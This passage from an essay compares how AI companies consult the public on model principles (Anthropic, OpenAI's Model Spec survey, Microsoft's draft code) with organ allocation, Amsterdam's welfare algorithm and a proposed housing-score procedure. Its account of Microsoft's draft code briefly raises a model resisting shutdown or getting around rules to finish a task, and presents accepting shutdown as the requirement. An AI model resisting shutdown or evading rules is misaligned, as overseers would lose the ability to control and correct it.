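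Anthropic had not committed to using the result. It kept its own constitution for Claude and, when it released Claude 3 in 2024, added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people.

### OpenAI's survey of model behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec is a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a survey of about the same size. The survey participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the US, and all could read English.

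OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies and explained their rankings without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

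The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. The figure probably counts pairs of replies, in which case random rankings would agree with people half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new text. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. Only the researcher noticed that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read all the answers from a much larger group.

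OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, put off others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. Reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about when judging one reply at a time, such as someone using a permissive rule for large-scale political manipulation. These risks are a fair reason not to follow the rankings automatically, but they are also a reason to tell participants about them and ask again. OpenAI did not check the final wording with participants.

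OpenAI was not bound by the survey, and it was least willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules, which users and developers can't override. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such exercises "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. So far, the public has supplied evidence, but OpenAI makes the decision. The company announced the results before publishing the revised Spec, so they don't measure any change in its models. It did publish the participants' answers, so other researchers can draw their own conclusions.

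### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's exercise is closer to the OPTN's public comment periods. On 14 September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft of a code for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It invited comments on the draft, which covers how it trains and uses its models (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

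Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. People can therefore comment on the ranking itself, whereas OpenAI's participants never saw one.

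Microsoft also asked for comments before using the draft in training, when they could still affect the result. It intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027. The OPTN, by contrast, asked for comments on its new lung weights only after they had taken effect. But Microsoft's commenters are self-selected, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI recruited their participants.

Microsoft will decide what to change. Anyone will be able to compare the revised code with the draft, but they will also need to see the comments to know whether a change came from the public.

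## Which features carry over to AI and which do not

Microsoft can invite comments on its draft code and then keep whatever wording it likes. A city that ranks applicants for supported housing (flats with staff who help tenants cope after homelessness or illness) has less freedom, because the law limits its choices and residents can vote out the councillors in charge. Das treats housing for homeless people as the same kind of problem as organs, since in both cases society controls a scarce good and has decided not to leave it to the market. A general-purpose language model is a different kind of problem:

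| | City's housing score | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Mainly one: whether people stay housed | Different for every use |
| Rule-maker | One public agency | Rival companies |
| People affected | Applicants and tenants, often with charities to speak for them | Users and non-users with little in common |
| Rule | Weights that anyone can read | Behaviour learned in training |
| Time between revisions | Years | Weeks or months |

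### Robinson's lessons from the kidney rule

David Robinson studied the US kidney rule because he hoped other fields could learn from it. He drew six lessons in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) transcribed as *Voices in the Code*. One is that a formula directs people's moral attention, which helps explain why the kidney debate neglected geography. Another is that numbers can be a "moral anesthetic". If Alice gets the kidney because she has more points than Bob, the decision looks like arithmetic, even though people chose the rule that denies Bob the kidney. A fellow panellist, J. Nathan Matias, described what can happen without a formula. On the fundraising site GoFundMe, where donors respond to individual stories, more than 40% of US Covid campaigns raised nothing, while 1% of campaigns raised a quarter of the money.

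Robinson found that participation creates public opinion, which he had expected to be a raw material, like coal, that officials could dig up and use. People who argued with one another for a decade changed their minds about what was fair, which is a reason to be wary of the one-off surveys that AI companies have run. Participation of this kind is also expensive. Patients had to find the time and money to attend, and they could follow the debate only because someone had paid for graphs, forecasts and plain summaries. Robinson thinks a central body should do this analysis once and share it, since the cost per decision falls as a rule governs more decisions. By that reasoning, companies whose models answer millions of questions a day could easily afford such analysis.

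Robinson's last lesson, drawn from the Holman lawsuit, is that participation doesn't always bring power. He also doesn't treat the kidney process as a model in every respect. Outreach was haphazard, and one activist got involved because his own kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. In an email that came out during congressional oversight, UNOS's chief executive compared public participation to a toddler's crayon drawing that a parent puts on the wall. Robinson replies that the experts wanted to maximise life years and ended up with something very different. That shows participation mattered in this case, but not that it usually does.

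In his talk for Data & Society, he named conditions that other fields may lack. Nobody can buy an organ, so the system depends on donors' confidence in it. Kidney medicine is also a small field. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week in treatment, and some of the same patients, doctors and officials met face to face for years. Housing applicants in one city could get to know its officials in a similar way, but a language model's users could not get to know its developers.

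### Participation that changes nothing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which developers take people's time and ideas without giving them a real say. *RelAItionship Building*, a 2025 study of recruitment, summarises the more serious charge that participation can manufacture consent for decisions that designers made undemocratically.

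Much of the evidence supports the critics. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an analysis of recent research which found that most projects inform or consult people rather than share control with them. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 projects that had a documented way for people to influence decisions. Even in this group, people helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but helped train a model in only 16 and develop one in nine. Mushkani warns that the map is incomplete because it relies on public documents found mainly through English and German searches.

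This pattern would not be a serious concern for a housing score, because applicants who have helped decide what a statistical model should predict don't need to fit it themselves. It matters more for language models, which acquire much of their behavior in training.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling". A company that intends its model for almost any use cannot identify everyone the model will affect or the harms they should discuss. People may vote on the model's principles, but they have no guarantee that their votes will change its behaviour and no say in whether the company builds it.

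Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to where models are used. People in one field, such as clinical care, journalism or finance, would agree on shared rules and tools, and each application would then consult the people it serves. For example, patients and clinicians might set rules for all chatbots that discuss reproductive health, and one clinic's patients could shape its fertility chatbot. This is the best proposal for general-purpose models because it restores an identifiable group of people to consult and a manageable set of harms to consider. But every application would still inherit the company's choices about the underlying model.

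### Leaving it to experts and elected officials

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes broad participation in AI governance. He argues that it uses a lot of resources, duplicates existing institutions and creates its own moral problems. He would rather make administrative and executive bodies more democratic. Robinson's research illustrates the moral danger. In surveys, people tend to put former alcoholics lower on the liver transplant list even when those patients would do better than others.

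Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that people cannot opt out of AI now that medicine, finance and the courts use it, so they should have a say in it. They accept that participation is costly and often superficial. They propose giving representative groups legal powers, including the power to refuse a system.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that the public can handle such questions, since citizens' assemblies have dealt with similarly complex problems with the help of teaching and expert advice. NICE's experience supports this, but it also shows how much influence the teachers can have. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) calls eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, but grants that democratisation may have drawbacks. An essay published by Publix, a German journalism centre,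 challenges the claim that only big technology companies have the skill and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic rivals. It argues that anyone who cares about democratic legitimacy should ask how to increase democratic control in practice.

For a housing score, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. A city already has councillors, officials and courts, and it could carry out Himmelreich's reform by giving applicants seats on a committee that advises those bodies. His point about duplication is much weaker for general-purpose models because, as *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) observes, private organisations do much of the governing of how those models behave.

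### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

A public agency can follow most of the standard advice and still fail. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. Like a housing score, it had one agency, one purpose and a formula that people could inspect, though it did not share out a scarce good. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it scored applicants on 15 facts, such as their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

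Officials first presented the plan to the city's Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. The council's feedback led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022, the council called for the experiment to end, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment. The project's manager doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input", which describes its feedback on the variables better than its call to end the experiment.

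In its first test, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Engineers changed how much each past case counted until the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants alike. But some biases remained in live use, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

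The testing worked, because the city found the problem in a pilot and stopped. The council had less effect because it became involved late and could change the details but not the decision. Amsterdam had defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations equally across groups. The council's main doubt was whether the city should screen people this way at all, which no test for bias could answer.

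### Mandate and final authority

A public mandate needs a law that names the responsible body, states its goals and rules out some outcomes, as US law does for organ allocation. A city council can provide this mandate by a vote under its existing housing powers. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* calls for a "legitimate mandate" wherever AI reshapes public services and working life. A company's customers can accept its terms, but they can't consent for other people, such as a tenant whose landlord uses the company's model to screen applications.

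A legislature's mandate can set limits that bind every company, and this part carries over well to AI. Shared limits keep a cautious company from losing customers to a rival that would accept fewer. A law that set out a model's full objectives would be much harder to write, because it would have to cover everything from medical advice to fiction.

People also need to know who can overrule a committee. Robinson observes that courts, legislatures and governments can always intervene, and that whoever loses in a committee may turn to one of them. The order is clear for a housing score, where the committee advises, the council decides and a court can check that the decision was lawful. An AI company decides for itself, subject to the courts and regulators of every country where it sells. It could name the person or board that makes the final decision on its principles and promise to publish any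 advice it rejects, but it could also withdraw that promise.

### Seats for the people affected

Committee seats work best when the people affected have organisations that can choose representatives and hold them to account. Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients had an association and a women's group, both dating from the 1970s. People who need supported housing may be harder to reach, but former residents and charities can speak for them if the city pays for their time. Robinson mentions participatory budgeting in Brazil, where organisers provided childcare and food at evening meetings.

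A general-purpose model has no such constituency. A company could appoint a dozen users, but they would represent no particular group. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) also casts doubt on whether methods for getting people's views on one element of a system will work for decisions about a large model's data, structure and purpose. Seats for representatives make more sense in a single field, such as health care, where patients' organisations already exist.

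### Drafts, forecasts and reasons

Forecasting a rule's effects by group requires running the rule on past cases. A city can rank last year's housing applicants under a draft score and count who would have got a flat. But a company drafting principles for a model cannot know how the model will follow them until it has trained and tested one, and the results will cover only the uses it thought to test. Forecasts are realistic for a particular use, such as ranking job applicants of different ages who have the same qualifications.

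Robinson is optimistic about governing learned systems because "there's always a whiteboard somewhere", a place where people decide whether a system's choices are acceptable. People likewise decide a language model's goals, how to test it and whether to release it. Outsiders could discuss these decisions without understanding the model's inner workings, but they would first need access to the discussions where the decisions are made.

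Written reasons carry over with the least change. Mushkani proposes recording, at a minimum, the stage at which people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input became a decision. Any AI company could publish such a record for its next consultation. Enforcement differs, because a court could order NICE to share its economic model, while AI companies mostly explain their principles voluntarily.

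### Exceptions

To ask for an exception, a person has to know that a rule affected her and be able to reach someone who can change the result. A city can tell every housing applicant her score and where to appeal. But Deborah Raji, a computer scientist on the panel that Hendrix transcribed, pointed out that the people who use AI systems are often not the people being evaluated. A tenant may never learn that a landlord rejected her because of an algorithm. Raji thinks people should at least know when this happens. She suggests that outside audits and real chances to object may be a useful alternative to gathering every perspective before launch.

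Her approach suits general-purpose models. A landlord, bank or hospital that uses a model to make a decision can hear the appeal because it has the facts of the case. But it can't fix the model, so recurring complaints need to reach the developer.

### Outcome records and revision

The US transplant registry is useful because every hospital reports the same events. Robinson told Stanford HAI that algorithms like the kidney rule need public audits and annual reports to give everyone a common point of reference. A city could record whether each applicant was in stable housing a year later, as long as it also tracked those it turned down. Das cautions that human behaviour in such fields is hard to predict, and that there may be little data on groups that seldom received help in the past. Even a good housing score will therefore make many mistakes.

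No single outcome can measure how well a model does when it drafts wills, tutors children and writes software, and rival companies have little reason to share their usage records. They could pool reports of serious failures, which would help uncover harms but wouldn't show how common those harms were unless the companies also disclosed how often people used the models. Records within one field are more promising, since hospitals, for example, already track what happens to patients.

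A rule also has to stay in place long enough for its effects to appear. A city can easily keep a rule that long, but a company may replace a version of a language model before a six-month consultation about it ends. Written principles can change more slowly than models. A company could revise its principles once a year and run the same published tests on each model version released in between. The tests would show whether the model followed the principles, but not what happened to the people who relied on it.

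### A procedure for ranking housing applicants

Suppose a city has 100 supported flats to fill each year and many more applicants. It could write its rule in eight steps:

| Step | What to publish | Who can object | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appoint a committee and name the final authority | Members, their interests and pay, and who can overrule them | Groups without a seat | Applicants' seats stay empty |
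| 2. Decide whether to use a score at all | Legal basis, costs and alternatives | Anyone, before the city council votes | The city signs a software contract before the vote |
| 3. Choose the goal and fixed limits | The questions, the answers and any dissent | Participants, and anyone the limits exclude | Small changes in wording reverse the answers |
| 4. Draft the score and forecast its effects | The formula, and forecasts by group beside caseworkers' past decisions | Anyone, for 60 days | Applicants cannot work out their own scores |
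| 5. Decide and give reasons | The vote, the changes and replies to the main objections | Anyone affected, through the council or a court | The city rejects advice without explaining why |
| 6. Run a trial | Results, beside limits set in advance | The committee, which can pause the trial | The city loosens the limits after seeing the results |
| 7. Launch with an appeals panel | Appeals and results, by ground and by group | Any applicant, with or without a caseworker's support | The same kind of appeal keeps succeeding |
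| 8. Follow outcomes and revise | A yearly independent report on people housed and people refused | Anyone, before the council votes on renewal | The council renews the rule without waiting for the report |

The committee comes first so that applicants can influence whether to use a score, which Amsterdam's council could not do. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly argues that participation in cities must cover commissioning and procurement, not only feedback after launch. The committee should not have a veto, because the city has to fill the flats somehow. But the council needs real alternatives to vote on, such as caseworkers' judgement, a queue or a lottery among eligible applicants.

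In step 3, the city should ask about results rather than weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) argues that attempts to learn people's preferences about organs typically confuse means with ends. In housing, points for time spent sleeping rough are a means, and the end is who gets a home and keeps it. Suppose that 10% of long-term rough sleepers would be in stable housing after a year without a flat and 50% with one, while the figures for people leaving hospital are 30% and 90%. Each flat then adds 0.4 of a stably housed person in the first group and 0.6 in the second:

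| Draft rule | Flats for rough sleepers | Flats for people leaving hospital | Extra people in stable housing after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest need | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Greatest gain | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Half each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Participants can now discuss whether giving rough sleepers half the flats is worth having ten fewer people in stable housing. Once they have chosen, analysts can look for weights that produce that result, as the lung team did. The fixed limits should rule out judgements of social worth, even popular ones.

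The draft should rely on facts that the city can check. Das mentions reports from Los Angeles that people lied about themselves to get a better score for homelessness services, and describes research on using later audits to encourage honest answers. The city could base its published description on the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, which gives the system's purpose, its number of data points, how it was tested for bias and the role of the employee who checks each flagged application. The city should add the formula and an estimate of how many eligible people never apply.

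During the trial, caseworkers would keep making the decisions while the city compared their choices with those the score would have produced. The city might agree in advance to stop the trial if the score disadvantaged any group more than the caseworkers did.

Appeals can reveal faults that the trial missed. If 20 of the 100 flats go to people who appealed, and 15 of those were fleeing domestic violence, the score does not properly account for domestic violence. The committee should then change the score so that people in that position no longer need to appeal.

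The rule should lapse after three years unless the council votes to renew it. By the end of the second year, everyone who got a flat in the first year will have had it for at least a year, which leaves the third year for the report, a new draft and public comment. The city also needs to keep its old method usable, or the council will have little choice but to renew.
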